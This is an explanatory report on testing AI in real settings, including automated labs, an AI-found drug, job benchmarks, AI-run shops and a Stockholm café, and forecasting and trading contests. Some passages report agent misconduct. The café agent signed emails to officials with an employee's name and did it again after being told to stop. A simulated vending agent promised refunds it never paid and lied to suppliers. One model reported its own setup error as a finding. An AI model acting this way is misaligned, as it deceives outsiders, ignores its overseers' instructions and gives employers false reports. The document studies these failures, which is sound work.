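Working out what a powder consists of is harder than measuring brightness, which is fairly simple. A disagreement over one set of powders lasted two years.

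A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. Its targets come from databases of materials that computer calculations predict to be stable. Models trained on published recipes propose up to five recipes for each target. If none of them yields a product that is more than half target material, another program suggests new recipes. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the laboratory had made 41 novel materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

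The identification depends on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. Software calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture of crystals would produce, then adjusts the proposal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Different structures can produce nearly the same pattern, so a good match does not prove that the proposed mixture is correct.

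Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed A-Lab's results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found four kinds of error among the 36 syntheses that the original paper classed as full successes. All but one of the syntheses had at least one kind of error, and a synthesis could have several.

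| Problem | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known material could explain the result | 24 |
| Very poor match between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| The material was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common problem concerned whether the atoms were ordered. In an ordered crystal, two metals such as magnesium and nickel each have their own set of positions, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. The databases contained ordered structures because the calculations can't easily handle a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. Chemists already knew many of the disordered versions, so A-Lab's products were new only if their atoms were ordered.

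X-ray measurements could distinguish an ordered version of Mg₃NiO₄ from a long-studied mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The ordered version should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacked that peak and fitted the mixture. X-rays could hardly have shown whether some other products were ordered. One contained tin and antimony, which have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so swapping them barely changes the pattern. Leeman and colleagues identified that product as a known relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

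Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 that the data did support the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In January 2026, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one material that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, and the title no longer includes the word "novel".

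The critics were right about novelty, but A-Lab's more modest achievement largely holds up, because its robots usually made something with the intended composition and basic structure. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which is reasonable for a test of whether the laboratory can follow a plan. It also acknowledges that many samples contained prominent by-products. A-Lab stopped trying once a sample reached 50% purity, but a chemist announcing a new material would normally need a much purer sample.

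Some later projects have people check the software's conclusions. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), a study of lithium compounds, researchers used automatic analysis during the experiments and then inspected every X-ray pattern by hand.

*What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) uses a benchmark based on 240 real syntheses. A specialist checked each result against other materials that might explain the pattern, as Leeman and colleagues had asked. One sample was 91.4% target material and 8.6% by-products, with an uncertainty of one or two percentage points.

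The benchmark's makers keep the targets secret, which presumably helps keep the answers out of training data. But this prevents them from publishing most of the X-ray patterns, so outsiders can't check the results as the A-Lab critics did, by reconstructing the data from published graphs. A benchmark of this kind has to give up some protection against contamination or some outside checking.

### A drug that reached patients

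Insilico Medicine, a drug company that uses AI, has extended the loop to patient trials of its drug rentosertib. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within a few years of diagnosis. The company's software identified TNIK, a protein that seems to promote the scarring, and other software generated a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug took about 18 months. Animal studies and safety trials in healthy people followed.

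The first trial to compare rentosertib with a placebo in patients was small. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), 17 patients took a placebo and 54 took the drug, in three groups of 18 with different doses. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air each patient could blow out after a deep breath.

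After 12 weeks, that volume had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day, and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The 95% confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. The difference between the two changes, 118.7 millilitres, matters most. If the groups are independent, a rough 95% interval for that difference is −11 to 248. This just includes zero, so the result is promising but could still be due to chance, especially since this was one of three doses tested.

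Seven of the 18 patients on that dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. These numbers are too small to show whether the drug was responsible, but they are a reason for caution about the dose that had the best lung results.

In China, Insilico skipped a medium-sized trial and went straight to phase 3, the large trial that normally comes before approval (Citeline, *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first phase 3 patient had received a dose. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks at about 50 sites, and the company expects first results by December 2029 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

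A success would be strong evidence that the drug works and good evidence that the software chose a useful target. It would be weaker evidence that AI is better than people at finding drugs, because people also find drugs that work, and companies tend to advance their most promising candidates. Success rates across many drugs are more useful for that comparison. AJMC reports that Insilico's own researchers have noted that AI-discovered drugs have generally failed in phase 2 about as often as others.

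A failure would be harder to interpret. The software might have chosen the wrong protein or designed a poor molecule for the right one, or the company's doctors might have picked the wrong dose.

### A rocket engine designed by software

Testing a machine can produce a clear result much sooner, since a rocket engine with poor cooling melts within seconds. In June 2024 LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, fired a 3D-printed copper engine at a test site in England. The engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, produced about 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift half a tonne, and survived a 12-second burn. The company said its software, Noyron, had generated the design without human intervention.

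Engineers wrote Noyron's code using formulas from physics, data on materials and the limits of 3D printers. It is not a language model and did not learn from examples of engines. Given a thrust and a choice of fuel, the code calculates the shape of the engine, including its cooling channels. The firing tested whether the code can produce a working engine, but most of the engineering knowledge came from the people who wrote it, so the result is little evidence about whether a frontier model could design an engine.

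Firing an engine for a few seconds on a test stand is also an easier standard than reaching orbit, Musk's example. An engine can pass the ground test and still be too heavy for a useful rocket or wear out before the flight ends.

### Testing the model or the whole laboratory

Some companies are now building laboratories for AI models to use directly. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes Petrichor, a start-up whose biology laboratory accepts experiments written in plain language by a model and returns the results without a person in between. If several models used the same laboratory, evaluators could compare the models under equal conditions, which is difficult when each AI company works with a different partner.

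People still do a lot of the work in automated laboratories. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that when a rack jams or a chemical runs out at A-Lab, the robots can't always restart, and a graduate student gets an alert and may log in from bed to fix the problem. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that an AI from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory can turn a scientist's goal into instructions for a robot and check its own work, but still needs an expert to supervise it. Separate trials are needed to test whether AI can help people with no laboratory training.

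The success rate of such a laboratory depends on the model, equipment and staff together. In 11 of A-Lab's 17 failures, for example, the reaction was too slow. The standard remedies are to regrind the powder and to heat it for longer or to a higher temperature, but the program that planned the experiments couldn't schedule these steps. When staff reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them further, two more target compounds formed, which raised the success rate from 63% to 67% with no change to the AI. Three other failures probably came from errors in the calculations behind the databases. At least one of those targets, YbMoO₄, is probably not stable, so no recipe was likely to produce it.

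Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Only 30% of the 353 recipes A-Lab tried produced their target. Its success rate for targets was 63% because a target counted as made if any of its recipes worked, much like a pass@k score on a written benchmark. A fair comparison of two models would give both the same targets, robots, staff and number of attempts.

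## Tests in paid work and running businesses

Tests of paid work mostly rely on human judges because most of this work doesn't produce a measurement. A market report or a set of building plans is good enough when the person who ordered it accepts it. A business also has customers, who choose whether to buy, and a bank balance that records the result. Researchers have built tests ranging from single tasks taken from a job to running a café with a lease and staff.

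### GDPval

For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The model receives the files it needs and returns a finished product, often a document or a spreadsheet. Another expert in the same occupation compares the model's product with a professional's version, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

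In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, just under 50%. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) reports that by the following spring GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%. These scores probably have less room to rise than they seem to. When OpenAI had pairs of experts grade the same work, they agreed only about 71% of the time, so even a clearly better model will lose some comparisons because of a grader's taste.

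A win means an expert preferred the model's version to one particular professional's, and both versions might contain mistakes. The score also counts every loss equally, although an employer thinking of handing over the job would care a lot whether the model formatted a table badly or invented a tax deduction.

GDPval also leaves out most of the work around a task. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, collected the files and written clear instructions. The model can't ask the client a question, and nobody sends the work back for changes.

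### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole projects. According to HR Leader, it contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelance platforms, where human professionals had already done the work for pay.

An agent receives the client's brief and files. Judges then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

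In the first round, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, and GPT-5's was 1.7%, or four projects. That difference is too small to rank the two, but all the agents clearly failed on nearly all the projects. Poor quality was the most common fault, affecting 45.6% of the failures, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

GPT-5 looked fairly close to professional level on GDPval, where it won or tied about two-fifths of its comparisons, but almost useless on the freelance projects. Those projects are larger, and an agent gets no credit for finishing half of one. Realism does not explain the whole gap, though, because many of the projects involve video, audio or 3D models, which the agents of 2025 handled badly, while GDPval consists mostly of office documents. The first-round scores are a poor guide to current agents, which can work for much longer without losing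 track.

No client paid for any of the agents' work. The judges had to imagine how a client would react, and real clients are less predictable. Some would accept a mediocre logo at a tenth of the price, while others would ask for changes and be happy with the second version.

### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch AI tested models on its own work in the Epoch Automation Reports, whose design Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the planning of new research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without human help.

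In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models against a rubric, a checklist of what Epoch expects from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. Epoch would still have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

A model can have a high average rubric score even when few of its results are usable. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but only 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰) meet all 20. If the chance for each requirement rises to 99%, the average score rises by only four points, but the share of attempts that need no correction more than doubles, to 82%. If real jobs are similar, rubric scores could rise for years with little economic effect and then have a large effect within a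 few months.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's style. The false finding is more worrying than the cluttered chart because it is harder to notice and an employer might act on it.

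Epoch dropped another task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks makes sense for tracking what remains, but it guarantees that the remaining set looks unautomated, so the headline result that no task passed excludes the chart task, which did pass.

The reports grew out of a smaller trial in February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular work. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected them to be able to do the work by the end of the decade. Another employer might have accepted some of the models' output in either test, since few organisations have Epoch's requirements for charts and research notes.

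### From an office shop to a café

In the spring of 2025, Claude managed an office shop for Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. The shop lost money, partly because Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes below cost.

Andon Labs later ran more machines with more models, reaching seven vending machines, six language models, over 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales ("not profits"), according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Customers can also exploit an AI shopkeeper. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one machine into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

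The company's most realistic test is the Andon Café in Stockholm, which opened on April 18, 2026. People make and serve the coffee, but an AI agent that Andon Labs named Mona manages the business. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first. Andon Labs told the agent to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any tools it lacked, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona activates about every 30 minutes to go through its tasks and email, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

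The AI agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a café started well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it read the lease and listed tasks in order of urgency, including registering as a food business and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests this kind of work, in which each step depends on earlier ones and on officials and landlords whose response times the agent can't control.

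Ordering supplies went much worse. The agent bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff explained the problem, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. To deal with fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for a menu of sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf to show customers the strangest purchases.

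Badly timed orders cost more than the problems with eggs. The agent missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in for it on his day off. When the agent missed the bakeries' deadlines, staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also sent ten orders to one supplier within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees.

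Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the mistakes on the agent's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once older orders fell outside this window, the agent could no longer take them into account. A written stock list would presumably have prevented some of the mistakes, so they reflect both the model and the software around it.

By June the café was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because Andon Labs wanted to compare the two models. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a barista said the new agent checked stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. On the day of the reporter's visit, most of the menu was unavailable, including cinnamon buns, which the agent hadn't ordered. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. The comparison is weak because GPT-5.5 inherited the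 café's reputation and napkin supply, and had very little money to start with.

### Conduct that the accounts don't record

The agent wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same thing in another colleague's name. It also messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is considered inappropriate in Swedish workplaces.

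Some of the AI's mistakes used up other people's time. For the outdoor seating permit, it sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the sketch for revision. When it needed to change an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison (2026) objects in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and wants a human to approve any outgoing action that affects others.

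Willison's proposal would protect outsiders, but it would also change the test. A person who approved every email would probably have caught the false signatures and the eggs, so the test would have measured how well the agent manages a café with a human supervisor. That may be more useful to measure, since few businesses would give an agent this much freedom. But Andon Labs wants to find out how agents fail before companies let them operate without oversight, and the emails sent without approval are the most important result for that purpose.

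### The café's money

In its first two weeks, the café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700), a decent start helped by two deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the sales figure includes both deals, they made up 27% of it. The café received the $952 before serving all 300 coffees, so some of the cost was still to come.

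By May, sales had passed $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, which implies spending of at least $21,700. Daily Sabah attributes much of this to one-time setup costs. If the café paid the $13,000 deposit from the same budget, the deposit made up about 60% of the spending. Landlords normally return a deposit on premises at the end of the lease, so an accountant would not count it as a loss.

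In June, a screen in the café showed a worse position, with 18,486 kronor left of a starting 300,000 (about $28,000). That starting figure is higher than the one from May. Andon Labs may have added money, but neither account explains the difference. The screen also showed that the café had lost another 715 kronor that day before lunch, which is better evidence of how the business was running than the 93.8% fall in the balance.

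A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona records fewer than 10 purchases on most days, according to the latest report, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (November 12, 2026). On many of those days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* (2026) reported 50 to 80 curious customers a day shortly after the café opened.

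Even at 100 kronor each, ten purchases bring in 1,000 kronor, which is less than a barista earns in a full day, so no manager could make a profit from them. It is unclear how much of the fall in trade is the manager's fault. Visitors who came for the novelty had no particular reason to come back, but regular customers also give up on a café that keeps running out of buns.

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, which an agent called Luna manages, had the same trouble. Thirteen days after it opened, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that "the novelty brings people in once" and that quality had to bring them back. By September, a Slashdot headline described the store as having no customers and losing money fast. This second failure makes bad luck with the Stockholm premises a less convincing explanation, though two failures under one owner don't show that AI agents can't run shops.

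### Profit as a grader

Profit has advantages over a rubric. It combines hundreds of decisions into one number and weights each mistake roughly by its importance, so wasting 120 eggs counts for less than going a week without bread. It also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what good management looks like.

Profit depends on much besides the manager. In an invented example, an AI manages a café that sells 1,500 items at $6 each in an ordinary month, for $9,000. Ingredients cost $3,000, wages $4,000, rent $1,500 and the AI's computing $400. The AI also took payment for an event and failed to tell the staff, so the café pays $900 in refunds and ends the month with a loss of $800.

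Each row of the table changes one thing about this account. The manager makes exactly the same decisions every time.

| Change | Effect | Month's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $800 loss |
| Press coverage brings 400 more sales, each worth $4 after ingredients | +$1,600 | $800 profit |
| The owner found cheaper premises, at $500 a month | +$1,000 | $200 profit |
| The account includes a twelfth of $12,000 in setup costs | −$1,000 | $1,800 loss |
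| The account includes 20 hours that the owner's staff spent on repairs, at $25 an hour | −$500 | $1,300 loss |

The same management can therefore look like a success or a failure, even if every figure is true. Misconduct can also turn the original loss into a profit of $100, if the manager promises the $900 in refunds and never pays them.

An agent in Andon Labs' vending simulation told customers that it would issue refunds and then didn't, and it lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. In a simulation, the only penalties for misconduct are those the programmers included. In a real business, customers can complain and authorities can impose fines, but often only after the test has ended. Some effects on other people are also never recorded in the business's accounts, such as the time that the Stockholm police spent on the café's bad sketch.

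People do part of the managing in these businesses, and the hours of repair work in the last row are easy to overlook. In Stockholm, the staff explained to the agent why the eggs were useless and why it shouldn't have sandwiches made ahead, and an Andon Labs employee who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical side. In San Francisco, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy Luna had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

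The staff also have more security than most shop workers. Andon Labs employs them directly and guarantees the pay of those in San Francisco, as Fortune (2026) reports. This protection is sensible, but it probably also makes the agent's job easier, because a barista whose wages depended on the café's success might have left by the summer, and the agent would have had to find a replacement.

An evaluator can make a profit figure much more informative by publishing the full accounts. The accounts should separate setup costs from daily trading, and sales in the opening weeks from later ones. They should also record the hours people spent correcting the agent, and exclude any money the agent made by breaking rules. A reader could then at least see whether an AI manager lost money on setup costs, such as a deposit, or on everyday stock, such as bread.

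### Realism and repeatability

The more realistic a test is, the harder it is to repeat. Vending-Bench 2, a newer version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business, is a compromise between realism and repeatability. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the test covers a simulated year of stock, prices and suppliers, and the score is the average of five runs.

| Test | What it adds | What a repeat requires |
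|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks and files from real occupations | The same files and a new round of expert graders |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole projects that a client once paid for | The same briefs, and judges who can assess everything from floor plans to games |
| Epoch Automation Reports | An employer's own standards and working environment | Epoch's staff, since another employer would have other standards |
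| Vending-Bench 2 | A year of decisions that affect each other, with simulated customers | Only computing time |
| Andon Café | Real customers, employees and officials | Another lease, another staff and months of trading |

Andon Labs runs its vending simulation hundreds of times to see what a model does, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. If an agent lies to suppliers in 60 of 200 runs, the evaluator can estimate a rate of 30% and check whether a new model lies less often. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has run only once, and the company changed the model partway through. A second café there would not repeat the same test, because people in the city would already have heard of the first.

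One run can still answer some questions. The café showed that an agent could get a business registered and staffed in 2026, and that it would use a colleague's name again after being told not to. It can't show how often either would happen. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls the café a personal favorite among tests of whether AI can do a whole job, and expects many more such tests, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of traditional benchmarks.

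Real businesses can also improve the simulations. Andon Labs used what it learned from its vending machines to add dishonest suppliers and late deliveries to Vending-Bench 2. The café has revealed more problems that a simulation could include, such as a bakery with a daily deadline and a delivery driver who arrives at a locked door at 5 a.m. Once programmers have built such problems into a simulation, they can test every new model under the same conditions.

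## Tests whose answers nobody has yet

The answer to an open question, such as the result of a future election or a proof nobody has found, can't leak because nobody has it yet. Tests built from open questions are also much cheaper to run than a test in which a model manages a café. A model can answer hundreds of these questions in a day, and later events or a computer program show whether it was right.

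### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance isn't simply wrong if the day stays dry, so a forecasting test has to score the probability itself. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability *f* and the result *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. Here are three invented forecasts:

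| Question | Forecast | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut interest rates this month? | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Will parliament pass the bill by June? | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Will the volcano erupt this year? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average is about 0.14. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so this forecaster did better than that despite getting the bill wrong.

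Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 100% would worsen it to 0.30, and reporting 50% would worsen it to 0.25. In general, if the forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The report affects only the second term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, gives no such incentive, because 51% and 99% count the same.

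Average Brier scores, however, are a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives 50% on every coin flip scores 0.125. One who gives 5% on every rare event but averages 0.15 on the coin flips scores about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. For anyone who cares mainly about wars or pandemics, a separate score for those questions is therefore more useful.

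### ForecastBench

The best-known test of this kind for AI is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how software collects new questions every night and releases a set every two weeks. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where the price or the average forecast serves as the crowd's probability. The rest are templates filled in from databases, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. AI teams get their questions 24 hours before the forecasts are due, which is too little time for people to answer them all by hand.

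In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as the public.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, which combines several models with its own search for recent information, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one between them about 41% of the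 time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was around 15%. These results are consistent with equal ability, but also with a modest difference in either direction.

The humans in the comparison haven't made any forecasts for it since 2024. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that this extrapolation gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

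Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular seasons in which professional forecasters compete with AI bots, so the comparison doesn't rely on the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a gap that could easily be due to luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The top four individuals in the summer 2026 season were still human, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the result depends heavily on which bots are on the team.

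Together, the two tests are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary yes-or-no questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes slightly further and says these systems equal or beat top humans. He adds that researchers don't yet know how far this extends to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

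### Copying the crowd

A model can also score well by repeating the market price instead of forecasting. ForecastBench includes that price with its market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

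*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying market prices. ForecastBench now reports results on the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100 after the adjustment for difficulty. According to Epoch AI, 50% means an uninformed guess and 100% means perfect foresight. In August 2026, a forecaster who copied every price would have scored 70.9 on market questions. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than a forecaster who copied it.

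Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system 76.6, so both seem to have added information beyond the price, which the superforecasters had also seen. But of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus argues that Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters should be tested without that correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the comparison group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi AI's system, which the institute had singled out for its high score on largely the same questions.

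Paleka and colleagues propose showing every model the crowd's forecast and scoring only the improvement on it. Copying the forecast then earns no points, but the test also becomes much harder, because a well-informed market leaves little room for improvement.

### Old questions as a substitute

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often use backtesting, which means asking models to forecast past events as if they didn't know the outcomes. Because these outcomes are already known, the models may have access to them.

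One way answers can reach a model is through its training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee the training data contains nothing later. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it produced the correct date. That answer could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

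Evidence from stock prices is clearer. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction.

Answers can also leak through web search, even with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that Google's filter let through major later information for 71% of the questions they checked, and the answer itself for 41%. For example, websites update old articles without changing the date, or display links to current news beside them. An AI model got a Brier score of 0.10 when it forecast from the leaky pages and 0.24 when it used clean ones, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time.

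Sometimes a model can infer the answer from the question itself. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because the tester already knows the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed such shortcuts.

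### One event that settles many questions

Questions about real future events avoid these leaks, but their answers are often correlated. A set written in September 2024 about American politics in 2025 might have included questions about student loans, tariffs and dozens of other policies, and the presidential election affected nearly all of those policies.

Suppose a test has 100 such questions, the election is a toss-up, and each event has an 80% chance if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster gives every event a 50% chance and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and gives every event the matching chance, 80% or 20%, which scores about 0.16 if the pick is right and 0.52 if it is wrong. The gambler's average, 0.34, is much worse. But if ten gamblers split evenly between the parties, five of them will finish ahead of every honest forecaster.

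Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who did this on purpose, structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each one. A model that happens to be overconfident about the election gets the same advantage without planning to. With hundreds of models on a leaderboard, the top one may be there because of a single lucky guess. The remedy is to repeat the test from different starting dates, so that no one election affects every round.

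### Trading with real money

Trading is an attractive test because a trader can't profit by copying the market price. Nof1, a research firm, set up the Alpha Arena contest partly to move AI research away from exam-like benchmarks. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six models each got $10,000 and the same instructions to trade six cryptocurrencies. They received prices and other market figures every few minutes, but no news. They could borrow to enlarge their bets, and in one example Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed a bet on bitcoin worth 20 times the money it put up.

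The contest ran for 17 days from October 18, 2025. The final balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a slightly larger loss for GPT-5, more than 62%, and notes that only the two Chinese models made money.

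That result should be read cautiously, because the ranking depended on when the contest ended. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that DeepSeek was well ahead after nine days, with $22,031. Had the contest ended then, DeepSeek would have won with a return of 120%, but it lost more than half of its money over the next week or so. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) later reported a live test in currency markets in which Qwen again came first, gaining 9.9%, while DeepSeek lost 15.1%.

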